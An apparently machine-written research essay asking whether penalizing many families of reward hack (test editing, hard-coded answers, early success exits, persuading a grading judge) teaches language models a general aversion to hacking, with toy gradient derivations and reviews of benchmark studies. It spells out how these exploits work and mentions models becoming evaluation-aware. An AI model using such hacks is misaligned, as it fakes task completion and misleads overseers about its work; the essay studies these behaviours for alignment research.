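# Does Penalizing Many Kinds of Reward Hack Produce General Correction in Language Models?

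## Background: penalties, exploit families and coverage

Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task as intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model attempts many tasks, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Because the scoring only approximates what the developers want, an attempt can score well without solving the task, and training then strengthens that behavior just as it would a real solution.

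Flaws of this kind are common. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) started with 1,860 command-line tasks from public benchmarks, prompted models to look for ways around the scoring, and confirmed that a model could pass 331 of the tasks dishonestly. The flaws were in the individual tasks rather than in shared software, so no single repair would have removed them all. Besides repairing tasks, developers therefore penalize the model when they catch it gaming one. The penalty is a reduction in reward that makes the detected behavior less likely.

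A penalty can reduce the reward hack it targets, but its effect on undetected hacks is much less clear. It is also unclear whether penalizing a model for many kinds of hack reduces the undetected kinds more than penalizing it just as often for one kind.

### One task and four ways to game it

In a small example task, a model must write a function that turns durations such as "1h30m" into seconds (here, 5,400). Its working folder holds a file for the function and a file of ten tests. The scoring program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the test process ends with a success signal. Test files sometimes contain mistakes, so failed attempts go to appeal. A second language model, the judge, reads the code and the first model's covering note, and can still award the 1. All other attempts get 0.

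An exploit family is a group of reward hacks that use the same kind of flaw. The model can use hacks from four different families here. It can open the test file and replace each check with one that always succeeds. It can write a lookup table of the ten expected answers, which won't work for any other duration. It can make its own file end the process with a success signal before the first check runs. Or it can write a note that gets the judge to accept broken code.

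All four are realistic. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists test editing, special-casing of test inputs and early exits among the known hacks in software-engineering tasks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) explains that the early exit works because the process stops before any check of the code runs.

A response can persuade a judge without containing an argument. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave fixed strings to models that grade mathematics answers. One of these judges accepted a single "{" as correct on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Reward hacking also depends on the type of judge used in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking in models trained against judges that do not reason before scoring, whereas models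 trained against reasoning judges kept improving when scored by a stronger judge.

### What a penalty changes

Write the penalized reward as

r' = r − λd

where r is the original reward, λ is the size of the penalty, and d is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it does not. The detector is whatever rule, classifier or judge decides which behavior receives the penalty.

Suppose the detector for the duration task compares the test file before and after the attempt, and λ is 1. An honest solution keeps its reward of 1, while the reward for an attempt that edits the tests drops to 0. An attempt that uses a lookup table doesn't change the test file, so d is 0 and the reward stays at 1. Training therefore continues to strengthen this undetected hack.

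The closest published match to this formula is in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could edit both the file that stated the puzzle and the file that checked the answer. A hacked success earned 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and a failure earned 0. Every hack requires changing a file, so a simple file comparison catches them all. Without a penalty, one model ended up hacking on about 96% of puzzles. All three penalties brought the rate below 20%, and the larger ones lowered it further.

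Even the largest of those penalties leaves a caught hack with a reward of 0.25, which is more than an honest failure receives. Whether this matters depends on how the model's other attempts at the task turn out. Khalifa and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model attempts each task several times. The usual form of GRPO normalizes each attempt's reward by subtracting the group average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts at the duration task fail honestly and one edits the tests. With no penalty, the hack's normalized reward is about +2.47. Setting λ to 0.5 leaves it at +2.47, because halving the only nonzero reward also halves the average and the standard deviation. If the other seven attempts instead solve the task, any penalty puts the hack below the group average, and training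 discourages it. So a penalty smaller than the reward has an effect mainly on tasks the model can solve honestly.

Undetected hacks also have the greatest advantage when problems are hard. Lyu and colleagues ran twelve pairs of training runs without penalties. The two runs in each pair differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the model. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge only in the run with hard problems. There was no pair in which it did so only in the run with easy problems.

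Detectors also flag some honest work, which then incurs the penalty λ. *Steering RL Training* compared penalties with screening, which leaves flagged attempts out of training. Penalties reduced hacking more, but with an inaccurate detector they also did more damage to coding performance, and in some runs the model learned to exploit flaws in the detector. Designers must also decide what counts as a hack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit of a test file, regardless of the outcome, but does not count reading the file. Yet the dominant hack in those experiments was to read a file and hard-code its contents.

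### Three outcomes

Suppose the developers penalize only test editing. The other three are held-out families, meaning they never appear in the penalized data and are used only for testing. The counts below are invented and cover 100 attempts at tasks like the duration task.

| | Edits tests (penalized) | Hard-codes | Exits early | Persuades judge | Solves honestly | Fails honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
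| Before penalties | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Narrow suppression | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 55 | 23 |
| Rerouting | 2 | 28 | 9 | 9 | 42 | 10 |
| Broad correction | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 30 |

Penalizing test editing can have three outcomes. In narrow suppression, the model uses the held-out exploit families about as often as before. In rerouting, it shifts from test editing to another hack that still earns reward. In broad correction, it also uses the held-out families less, without a matching loss of legitimate behavior. Test editing falls by the same amount in all three outcomes, so a developer who measures only that family cannot tell which one occurred.

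Lyu and colleagues demonstrated rerouting clearly by repeating four of their runs with one judge-fooling pattern rejected by rule, which is equivalent to a perfect detector for that pattern with λ at 1. In all four runs the model went on to exploit a different pattern, and in three it was the one predicted in a forecast recorded before training. However, the researchers had mixed all fourteen patterns into an earlier round of fine-tuning, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. Control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The result therefore concerns a model that had already learned alternative patterns.

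The condition about legitimate behavior is needed because the hacking rate alone can make a failed intervention look successful. Khalifa and colleagues also tried adding prompt instructions that forbade tampering with the tests. Hacking fell faster than it did under penalties, but with the stricter wording, the share of puzzles that the model actually solved fell to zero.

### Variety is not amount

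Coverage is the range of exploit families, environments and phrasings that the penalties reach. An environment is the task, tools, files and scoring procedure in which the model acts. If developers penalize test editing in the duration task and also in a web application written in another programming language, they have added an environment but not an exploit family. Phrasing is the wording of the prompt, which can vary while the task and the available exploit stay the same. For example, developers might write "make the tests pass" in one prompt and "implement the function as described" in another. Coverage is separate from the number of examples, since a thousand penalized test edits in the duration task under one prompt cover only one family, one environment and one phrasing.

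Counting families by name is misleading when one of them supplies nearly all the examples. A better count is the effective number of families,

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of penalized examples that come from family i. Take 1,000 penalized examples: 970 test edits, 10 lookup tables, 10 early exits and 10 persuaded judges. The test edits contribute −0.97 ln 0.97, or about 0.030, to the sum, and each of the small families contributes −0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.046. The total is 0.168, and exp(0.168) is about 1.18. By name there are four families here, but the data are barely more varied than if there were one. An even split of 250 each would give exactly 4.

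Real collections are also skewed, though less drastically. Bercovich and colleagues sorted their 3,632 hacked attempts into eleven overlapping categories. The largest, code that passes the tests but contains no real logic, covers 2,243 attempts, and the smallest covers 38. If each label counts as one example, the effective number of categories is about 7.2.

The shares should describe penalties the model actually received, not those the detector could have given. Before Lyu and colleagues planted their patterns, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the fourteen, so a detector built for all fourteen would have had almost nothing to penalize.

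The effective number also does not predict what a model will learn. Khalifa and colleagues found that hacks in 1.2% of the example solutions used for fine-tuning were enough to make several models hack heavily in later reinforcement learning. Those examples taught hacking rather than discouraging it, but the result gives reason not to assume that ten penalties in a thousand have no effect. The formula also gives four near-copies of one trick the same score as four unrelated tricks, so it needs to be read alongside measurements of how closely the families are related.

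Testing this question requires comparing models trained with the same number of penalized examples. Suppose one model receives 1,000 penalties for test editing, and another receives 1,000 spread evenly over test editing, lookup tables and early exits. Neither is penalized for persuading the judge, which is the held-out family. The question is whether the second model persuades the judge less often than the first while solving at least as many tasks honestly. If the second model had received 3,000 penalties, any improvement could be due to either the variety of penalties or their number. A fair test also has to rule out the possibility that the second model improves only because one of the added families resembles the held-out one.

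### Where one family ends and another begins

Whether an exploit counts as "unseen" depends on how families are divided, and researchers divide them quite differently. The duration task has four families, based on which part of the scoring fails: the test file, the fixed list of inputs, the success signal or the judge.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, distinguish 54 kinds of hack in ten categories. They put test modification in its own category and hard-coded outputs in another, test case targeting. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, merged eleven public datasets, including Deshpande and colleagues', into six categories, and they classify both test modification and hard-coded lookup as "evaluation gaming". So if developers penalize test edits and then find fewer lookup tables, they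 have evidence about an unpenalized category under the first scheme but about the penalized category under the second. Quan and colleagues also have a category called "reward tampering" for overwriting the function that computes the reward. Replacing the checks in the duration task's test file could reasonably count as either evaluation gaming or reward tampering.

Whether a change in behavior counts as transfer between exploit families depends on how the families are defined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts hacks by the part of the system they attack, placing judge manipulation at the level of the evaluator and test rewriting at the level of the environment. A drop in judge persuasion after penalties for test editing would therefore count as transfer across a major boundary. Lyu and colleagues use much narrower categories, with fourteen families inside what the duration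 task treats as one. The switch from one string to another in their experiment is rerouting between families under their definition, but it stays within a single family under the broader one.

Some hacks fit two categories at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses six categories, including tampering with the evaluation, special-casing the visible checks, and "denial-of-evaluation", which covers attempts to crash or disrupt the scoring. An early exit could count as both tampering and denial-of-evaluation. Thaman records every category that an attempt triggers and picks a primary one by a fixed order of precedence. This is sensible for record-keeping but does not solve the problem for penalties. About 39% of the instances that Deshpande and colleagues collected contain more than one type of hack, and the most common overlap is between test modification and test case targeting.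 If a model edits the tests and writes a lookup table in the same attempt, the penalty for the edit also penalizes the table, so hard-coding is not really held out, however the attempt is labeled.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed that avoids much of this. It has 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own scoring program that contains its own flaw, so the open flaw determines which family an exploit belongs to. But each new family also has a new scoring procedure, so part of the environment changes along with the kind of exploit.

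The effective number also depends on the boundaries between families. Deshpande and colleagues divide test modification into six kinds, including deleting tests, weakening their checks and extending their time limits. If the 970 test edits in the example above were spread evenly over those six kinds, and each kind counted as a family, the effective number would rise from 1.18 to about 6.7 without any change to the training examples.

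## How a varied set of penalties could teach a general rule

### Ruling out narrow rules

A penalty makes an attempt less likely without identifying what was wrong with it. Suppose the developers of the duration task penalize only test editing. Both "do not edit test files" and "do not claim credit for unsolved tasks" would account for every penalty the model receives. Only the second rule also forbids lookup tables, early exits and misleading notes to the judge, but the model is never penalized for those, so the penalties fit both rules equally well.

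Penalizing more families breaks the tie. In this table, a rule fits if it forbids every kind of hack penalized so far.

| Families penalized | "Do not edit test files" | "Let every test run as written" | "Pass tests only with working code" | "Do not claim credit for unsolved tasks" | One separate ban per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test editing | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| + early exits | No | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
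| + lookup tables | No | No | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| + judge persuasion | No | No | No | Fits | Fits |

An early exit leaves the test file untouched, so the rule "do not edit test files" can't explain why it is penalized. Penalties for a lookup table, which lets every test run, and for a misleading note to the judge, which doesn't involve passing tests, rule out other narrow rules. By the last row, the only remaining explanations are one general rule and the list of separate bans.

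Penalizing more families of hacks can't rule out that the model has learned a list of separate bans, because the list can always grow by one more ban. This matters because only the general rule would forbid a fifth, unpenalized family. Wider coverage does make the list longer, so a learner that favors short rules would move toward the general one. But elimination alone gives no reason to think that neural network training favors short rules.

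The same reasoning applies to environments. If all the penalties come from Python projects, the rule "do not edit test files in Python projects" also fits them. It stops fitting once the developers penalize a test edit outside a Python project.

Rewards also count as evidence, and they can favor the narrow rule. If the model writes lookup tables during training and keeps its reward of 1, the general rule "do not claim credit for unsolved tasks" forbids something that earned the same reward as honest work, so the narrow rule "do not edit test files" fits the full set of rewards better. The general rule fits as well as the narrow one only while undetected hacks are rare in training.

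### Can a list of bans be enough?

Some developers penalize hacks with an explicit list. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing against a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent responses and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favor. It could add one new penalty each time, and a judge then checked every response against the current list. The reward was

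r' = r − λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

where each h is 1 if the judge finds that habit in the response, and λ was 0.5.

The evolving list of penalties worked well, and late in training the counseling model scored 3.84 on an outside benchmark of counseling quality, against 3.39 for a model trained on the reward model alone. But the correction could be specific. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the evolving list, it grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it, and any penalties already active did not hold it back. This is one verbal habit in one task, and such habits may have less in common than different ways of cheating on a test. Still, for this habit the model behaved as though it had learned the separate prohibitions it was trained on rather than a general rule.

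*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for prohibitions because errors are discrete and enumerable while good responses are not, so training can eliminate errors one region at a time and leave only good responses. Its main evidence comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), in which Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 mathematics problems using only its wrong answers. The model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.6% for PPO, a standard method that learns from both right and wrong answers.

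That result is striking, but the penalties in it covered every wrong answer. The program compared each final answer with the correct one, so nobody had to list the mistakes that could lead to a wrong answer. A detector for test editing catches only some reward hacks, and the ones it misses keep their full reward.

### One training step with separate hacks

A small calculation shows what happens to a hack that the detector misses. Suppose an attempt at the duration task has four possible outcomes. The model has a number θ_a for each outcome a, called a logit, and the probability π_a of that outcome is proportional to exp(θ_a). The average reward is J. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact slope of J with respect to each logit:

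∂J/∂θ_a = π_a(r_a − J)

Training moves each logit in proportion to this slope, so the logit rises if the outcome's reward is above the average and falls if it is below.

In this example, hack A is test editing, and a penalty of λ = 2 lowers its reward from 1 to −1. Hack B is a lookup table, which the detector misses. The average reward is J = 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.21. The last column shows the probabilities after one step of size 1.

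| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Slope | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 0.50 | 1 | +0.395 | 0.649 |
| Hack A (penalized) | 0.30 | −1 | −0.363 | 0.182 |
| Hack B (undetected) | 0.01 | 1 | +0.0079 | 0.0088 |
| Failure | 0.19 | 0 | −0.0399 | 0.160 |

The step raises the logit of B, the undetected hack, but B's probability falls from 1% to 0.88% because the logit for honest success rises much more. B's share of the remaining hacks rises from 3.2% to 4.6%.

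On a harder problem, B becomes more likely in absolute terms as well. Suppose honest success has a probability of only 0.05, A has 0.80, B has 0.01 and failure has 0.14. The average reward is now −0.74, so B's reward of 1 is far above average. The penalty begins to shift the model toward B, with one step raising B from 1% to 1.17% and lowering A from 80% to about 75%.

Further training also never corrects B. Its reward of 1 is the maximum, so the average reward J can't exceed it and B's logit never falls. Mei and colleagues prove that this kind of training, run long enough with exact gradients, brings the average reward to its maximum. Here any mixture of honest success and B reaches that maximum, so all such mixtures score equally on the training objective.

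Penalizing A shifts its probability mostly to the outputs that were already most likely. Zhu and colleagues show that penalizing one output raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. In the first example, A's negative reward alone adds 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 to the slope for honest success, but only 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003 to the slope for B. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version, called the squeezing effect, in which penalizing an already very rare output can lower its probability only slightly and mainly concentrates probability on the dominant output. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also derives that the most probable of the remaining outputs is sure to gain probability. Penalizing test editing therefore helps if the model's main alternative is honest work, but if the main alternative is a lookup table, the penalty mostly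 makes the lookup table more likely.

### Adding a feature that hacks share

So far each outcome has had its own logit, so a penalty on A could affect B only by changing the average reward. In a real network, the same parameters contribute to many behaviors. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives a general account of how training on one prompt changes a model's response to another. The change depends on a kernel, which measures how similarly the model's parameters affect the two outputs. If the outputs depend on entirely different parameters, the kernel is zero and training on one prompt doesn't change the response to the other.

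The simplest version for reward hacks gives each hack's logit two parts:

z_i = θ_i + s·w

The number θ_i is specific to family i, while w is common to all hacks and affects each with strength s. One might think of w as a general tendency to seek credit without doing the task. Theorists have studied this kind of model, in which logits are weighted sums of features, for its own sake, for example in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025).

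Suppose the developers penalize K families equally, so that training pushes each family's logit down with the same force g, and let the step size be η. The effect on an unseen family follows in four steps:

- Each penalized family's own number θ_i falls by ηg.
- The shared number w receives a push of sg from each of the K families, so it falls by ηsKg.
- A penalized family's logit falls by ηg + s(ηsKg) = ηg(1 + s²K).
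- An unseen family has no penalties of its own, so its logit falls only through w, by s(ηsKg) = ηgs²K.

The unseen family's fall, as a fraction of a penalized family's fall, is therefore

s²K / (1 + s²K)

| Strength of the shared feature | K = 1 | K = 6 | K = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 50% | 86% | 96% |
| s = 0.2 | 4% | 19% | 50% |

The effect of penalizing a single family carries over substantially when the shared feature is strong but barely at all when it is weak. Even with a weak feature, penalizing 25 families brings the fraction that carries over to one half. If s is 0, the fraction is 0 for any number of families.

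These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate anything about a real model. Nobody has measured s for a language model's reward hacks. Khalifa and colleagues found that larger penalties for file tampering also reduced hard-coding on a separate coding benchmark, which is some reason to think s isn't zero.

### More variety or more penalties?

The table overstates the effect of variety because each new family also adds penalties. If developers divide a fixed total force G among K families, each family receives g = G/K. The unseen family's logit then falls by ηs²G, which does not depend on K. In this model, a thousand penalties for test editing and a thousand spread over 25 families have the same initial effect on the unseen family. The fraction still rises with K, but only because each penalized family's logit falls less.

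Variety can still help later in training, when a single family no longer produces penalties. Zhu and colleagues point out that negative updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Suppose the developers continue until every penalized logit has fallen by 5, which cuts the odds of those hacks by a factor of about 150 against an outcome whose logit hasn't changed. With s = 0.2 and one penalized family, an unseen hack's logit falls by only 0.19, so the hack keeps about 83% of its original odds against that outcome. With 25 families, its logit falls by 2.5 and it keeps about 8%.

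The 25 families also have the advantage of receiving 13 times as much total penalty before the model stops using them. A model penalized only for test editing may stop editing tests long before its thousandth penalty, and the shared feature then stops changing.

### What the undetected hack still earns

The formula also ignores the unseen family's own reward. Putting the shared feature into the four-outcome example shows how much this matters. A pushes w down with a force of 0.363s, while B pushes it up with a force of 0.0079s. The total change in B's logit is

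0.0079 − 0.355s²

For s = 1, B's logit falls by 0.347. For s = 0.2, it falls by only 0.006, less than half as much as it would without B's reward. Below about s = 0.15, it rises.

The balance also shifts as training succeeds. Suppose honest success now has a probability of 0.80, A has 0.005, B has 0.01 and failure has 0.185. A is now too rare for its penalty to have much effect on the shared feature, but B still earns 1 on every use. With s = 0.2, B's logit rises again; it would keep falling only if s were above about 0.52. So penalties on one family can suppress an undetected hack at first and then allow it to recover. Penalties on other families that are still common would continue to suppress it.

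A feature shared by several kinds of reward hack can also appear in honest work. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalizing wrong mathematics answers sometimes reduced the likelihood of correct ones, or kept it from rising much. The researchers reduced this effect with smaller penalties on the parts of wrong answers that most lowered the likelihood of correct ones. Penalizing reward hacks could similarly teach a model to avoid, for example, changing any file in the test folder, which would reduce several kinds of hack but also legitimate repairs to faulty tests.

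### Hacks that never receive a penalty

K is the number of families the model is actually penalized for, which can be far smaller than the number the detector covers. Khalifa and colleagues broke down the hacks of two of their puzzle-solving models, with each model always choosing its most likely output. The larger model disabled the check in 99.97% of its hacks and never changed the target number. The smaller one changed the target number in every hack and never touched the checker's file. A file comparison catches both kinds of cheating, but each model would be penalized for essentially one kind, leaving the other untrained.

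Detection further limits the range of penalties. Baldo and colleagues' method can propose a penalty only for a habit that appears in the small sample of responses under review, with evidence from at least two prompts, so it can miss a rare hack. Developers also can't assume that a detector with a good record will recognize a new kind of hack. Quan and colleagues caution that a strong result on one dataset is limited evidence about an unseen source.

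### Features that mark the setting

The penalized attempts may all come from the same training system, with the same folder layout and detector. The model could then learn to avoid hacks only in that setting, and adding more families of hacks from the same setting would not show whether it had learned this narrower rule or the general one.

The shared-feature model can represent this by giving every hack in the training setting a further common feature of strength t, which the same hacks lack elsewhere. By the same derivation, a penalized family's logit falls by ηg(1 + s²K + t²K) in training, while an unseen family's logit in another setting still falls by ηgs²K. With s = 0.2, t = 1 and K = 25, the unseen family's logit falls only 1/27 as far as a penalized one's, or about 4%. Adding more families hardly raises this fraction, because it can never exceed s²/(s² + t²), which is also about 4%.

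If the developers test the held-out family in the training setting, the marker is still present, and the fraction is 26/27, or about 96%. The test could therefore suggest almost complete transfer when there is almost none in other settings.

Some evidence suggests that prompts are weak markers of this kind, at least for learning to hack. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained to hack under a "Programmer" prefix hacked in 49.8% of its responses under that prefix and 53.6% under a prefix that explicitly prohibited hacking. But the experiment rewarded hacking rather than penalizing it, and changing the prefix is a much smaller change than changing the tools or scoring.

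### Room for exceptions

The 1 in the denominator of s²K/(1 + s²K) comes from θ_i, the part of the logit that belongs to a single family. Without θ_i, the model could suppress one hack only by suppressing them all, and transfer would be complete. The more easily the model can adjust families separately, the less it relies on the shared part. If the separate part has strength c, the fraction becomes s²K/(c² + s²K). With s = 0.2 and K = 25, this is 50% when c = 1 and 20% when c = 2.

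A large language model has enough capacity to learn a general reluctance to game the scoring and still keep an exception for lookup tables if those continue to earn reward. In the simple model, w falls while θ for lookup tables rises to make up the difference. So elimination can rule out "do not edit test files" but may leave a general rule with exceptions wherever the detector has gaps.

### Herd's case for broader training sets

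In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd argues for variety at a larger scale. He asks whether good behavior learned in ordinary chatbot tasks will carry over to high-stakes decisions, and he draws on his years in a laboratory that trained neural networks to recognize objects. Developers can broaden a training set, he writes, by varying the relevant dimensions, which determine the right answer, or the irrelevant ones, which should not affect it.

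Herd's example is a network that learns to recognize forks. The number of tines is relevant, while the lighting, viewing angle and surface pattern are not. A network trained on forks with three and five tines has examples on both sides of a four-tined fork. A six-tined fork is outside the range of tines in its training, even if the lighting and angle are familiar. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below, through a transparent table and against a light, is even further from the training examples. All of these cases can be called "out of distribution", but Herd argues that whether the network gets a case right depends on how far out it is and in which direction.

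For alignment, he would broaden the relevant dimensions by training directly on the decisions that matter most. In one of his scenarios, a user argues convincingly that the model should help copy its own weights out of its developer's control. In another, the model realizes that it could influence people to run the world in ways nearly everyone would prefer. He would broaden the irrelevant dimensions by varying the context, details and length of such scenarios. He suggests that a small proportion of these examples might be enough to help, at little extra cost. He doesn't claim that this would solve alignment, and notes that little existing work tests it directly. His closest precedent is a 2016 experiment in which varying the wall colors, lighting and furniture in a flight simulator helped a system fly in the real world.

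Penalties for reward hacks fit this scheme well because exploit families vary along a relevant dimension, while environments and phrasings vary along dimensions that should be irrelevant. The shared-feature model suggests that developers would want both kinds of variation. Penalizing more exploit families puts more pressure on the features that hacks share, and using more environments weakens the features that mark the training setting.

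In the comments, a reader objects that it's unclear what the relevant dimensions are or how anyone would identify them. Tines are easy to count, but a language model's inputs are long sequences of tokens with no natural ordering by meaning. The reader adds that there are so many possible inputs that covering even slightly more of them would either spread the examples far too thinly or require vastly more data. Herd replies that he doesn't know how to identify the dimensions and doesn't think anyone else does. He expects them to include abstract ones, such as harmlessness or following instructions, and to depend on the training.

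Reward hacks are an easier case than ethics in general, because developers can list the parts of a scoring procedure that could fail. But transfer depends on which features the model uses, and these may not match the families into which people sort exploits. Two families that look unrelated to a developer may depend on nearly the same parameters, while two variants of test editing may have little in common inside the model.

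Herd warns that honesty training could mostly strengthen a narrow feature the model has probably learned, such as "honesty-when-someone-can-tell", rather than the general honesty feature developers may be hoping to strengthen. Another reader suggests that this may already have happened, since Anthropic seems to have tried the kind of training Herd proposes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more aware of being under evaluation. Herd accepts that the attempt seems to have backfired, though neither offers an experiment that isolates the cause. He guesses that the ethical scenarios were too few and too similar in form, which made them easy to recognize as tests. He thinks more varied contexts should help, but he isn't sure how much.

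## How closely reward hacks are related to one another

Penalizing some exploit families can reduce an unseen family only if the model treats these families as having something in common. Researchers haven't measured this directly, but they have looked at whether models that use one hack also use others, and whether teaching a model some hacks leads it to use others. Very few experiments penalize one family and then measure another.

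### Models that use one hack and not another

TextArena is a collection of text-based games for testing language models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 of its games and called the result Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The model plays through a wrapper that adds a mock filesystem, with commands for listing, reading, writing and decrypting files. Because the researchers planted every hack, they don't need a judge to decide whether a model cheated. For each hack, a program checks what the model has just seen and what it does next, and returns 1 if the action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise.

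Thirteen single-player games have the answer in a hidden file, and reading that file counts as a hack. Five of the thirteen also have a bug in their source code, which the model can inspect. In Wordle, for example, the buggy program accepts words that are too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. In Tower of Hanoi, it lets a larger disk sit on a smaller one. In the eight two-player games, the model can read a leaked file containing both players' instructions, or write to a file whose contents appear in the opponent's input on every turn.

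Twelve models played each game in five runs of three consecutive games. A run counts as hacked if the model triggered a hack in any of the three. These are the average rates, with six of the models:

| | Reads hidden solution | Exploits planted bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Edits opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
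| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

Roth and colleagues conclude that how much a model hacks in one setting does not predict how much it hacks in another. The best example is the two hacks that involve reading a file, either the hidden solution or the opponent's instructions. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the rates of these two hacks is only about 0.18, though a developer might well group them together because each consists of opening a file that gives an unfair advantage. o3 read the hidden solution in 29.1% of runs but never read the opponent's instructions, while Kimi K2.5 read the hidden solution in only 1.8% and the opponent's instructions in 31.4%.

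The correlation between reading the hidden solution and exploiting a bug is even lower, at about 0.01, but it deserves less weight because each model's rate for bugs comes from only about 25 runs. Sampling error alone could give these rates a standard deviation of up to 9.5 percentage points, and their actual standard deviation is about 10.5. The models may therefore hardly differ in how often they exploit bugs, and if so, no other rate could correlate much with this one.

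The rates also reflect both a model's willingness to use a hack and its chance of finding it. Models hacked less when the researchers made the hacks harder to reach, and mostly hacked more when the games were harder. Some of the planted bugs were easier to spot than others. A rate of zero may therefore mean that the model never found the hack.

Even a true correlation of zero would not rule out transfer from penalties. In the shared-feature model, different training histories could give each language model a different mix of hacks, and a penalty that lowers the shared part would still reduce all of them. The TextArena results do show that developers can't use one hack as a stand-in for the rest when they measure a model.

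Roth and colleagues also tested whether hacking persists by having models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. A model that had read the hidden file once almost always did so again. But the hidden file was the only hack available, so the experiment could not show whether one hack leads to others.

### Teaching some hacks and testing others

EleutherAI's testbed, djinn, allows a more direct test, because researchers can train a model on some exploit types and test it on others. Each of its roughly 750 coding problems has a flawed scoring program and a secure one for comparison. A model could in principle work out the flaw from hints in the problem description, which are presented as specifications, logs or error messages. The 26 exploit types range from inserting a particular string as a comment to replacing the test inputs with ones whose answers are already known.

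EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of reward hack and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, open models from Alibaba and OpenAI, both found about 35% of the exploits. When the prompt didn't ask for hacks, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%.

The two models were about equally able to find a hack, but their tendency to use one without being asked differed at least fivefold. Fine-tuning on some exploits made GPT-OSS, but not Qwen, significantly more likely to use unfamiliar ones unprompted. The training mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, rather than teaching them new ones. One exception was "mock functionality replacement", which Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find only after fine-tuning.

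Penalties are meant to change what a model does when it isn't asked to hack, so a penalized model that can still find a third of the exploits on request has not necessarily failed. If developers test held-out families only with prompts that ask for hacks, they could mistake a remaining ability to hack for a remaining tendency to do so.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI split the types into 14 for training and 10 for testing, and dropped two that had produced poor problems. GPT-OSS 20B's exploit rate on the test types rose from 0.03% near the start of fine-tuning to 61% near the end. EleutherAI describes the training data inconsistently. It says in one place that the model was fine-tuned on the training exploits, which would make the transfer remarkable, but elsewhere gives the training data as 611 problems from the test split. If the second description is right, the 61% mostly reflects direct training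 on the test types.

The follow-up also looked at how the hacks began. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 hacks followed reasoning with no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, this was true of 16.7% of 192 hacks. EleutherAI concludes that in the early hacks, ordinary reasoning seemed to lead to exploitative code by accident. If the same happens in reinforcement learning, very early penalties would mostly affect coding habits, because the model would not yet have much of a general tendency to look for loopholes.

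Even with a clean split, djinn's exploit types have much in common. EleutherAI notes that the training and test exploits were closely matched in style, format and genre, since every one was a programming question with some possible exploit. The hints are another similarity, so a model could do well on unfamiliar types by learning to act on odd details in the problem description, without learning anything more general about scoring.

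Hacking also spreads between environments that differ more. Yudelson and Ivanov, working in the MATS research fellowship, used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments with exploitable scoring. Both models learned to hack, and they also hacked in held-out environments that were structurally different from the training ones.

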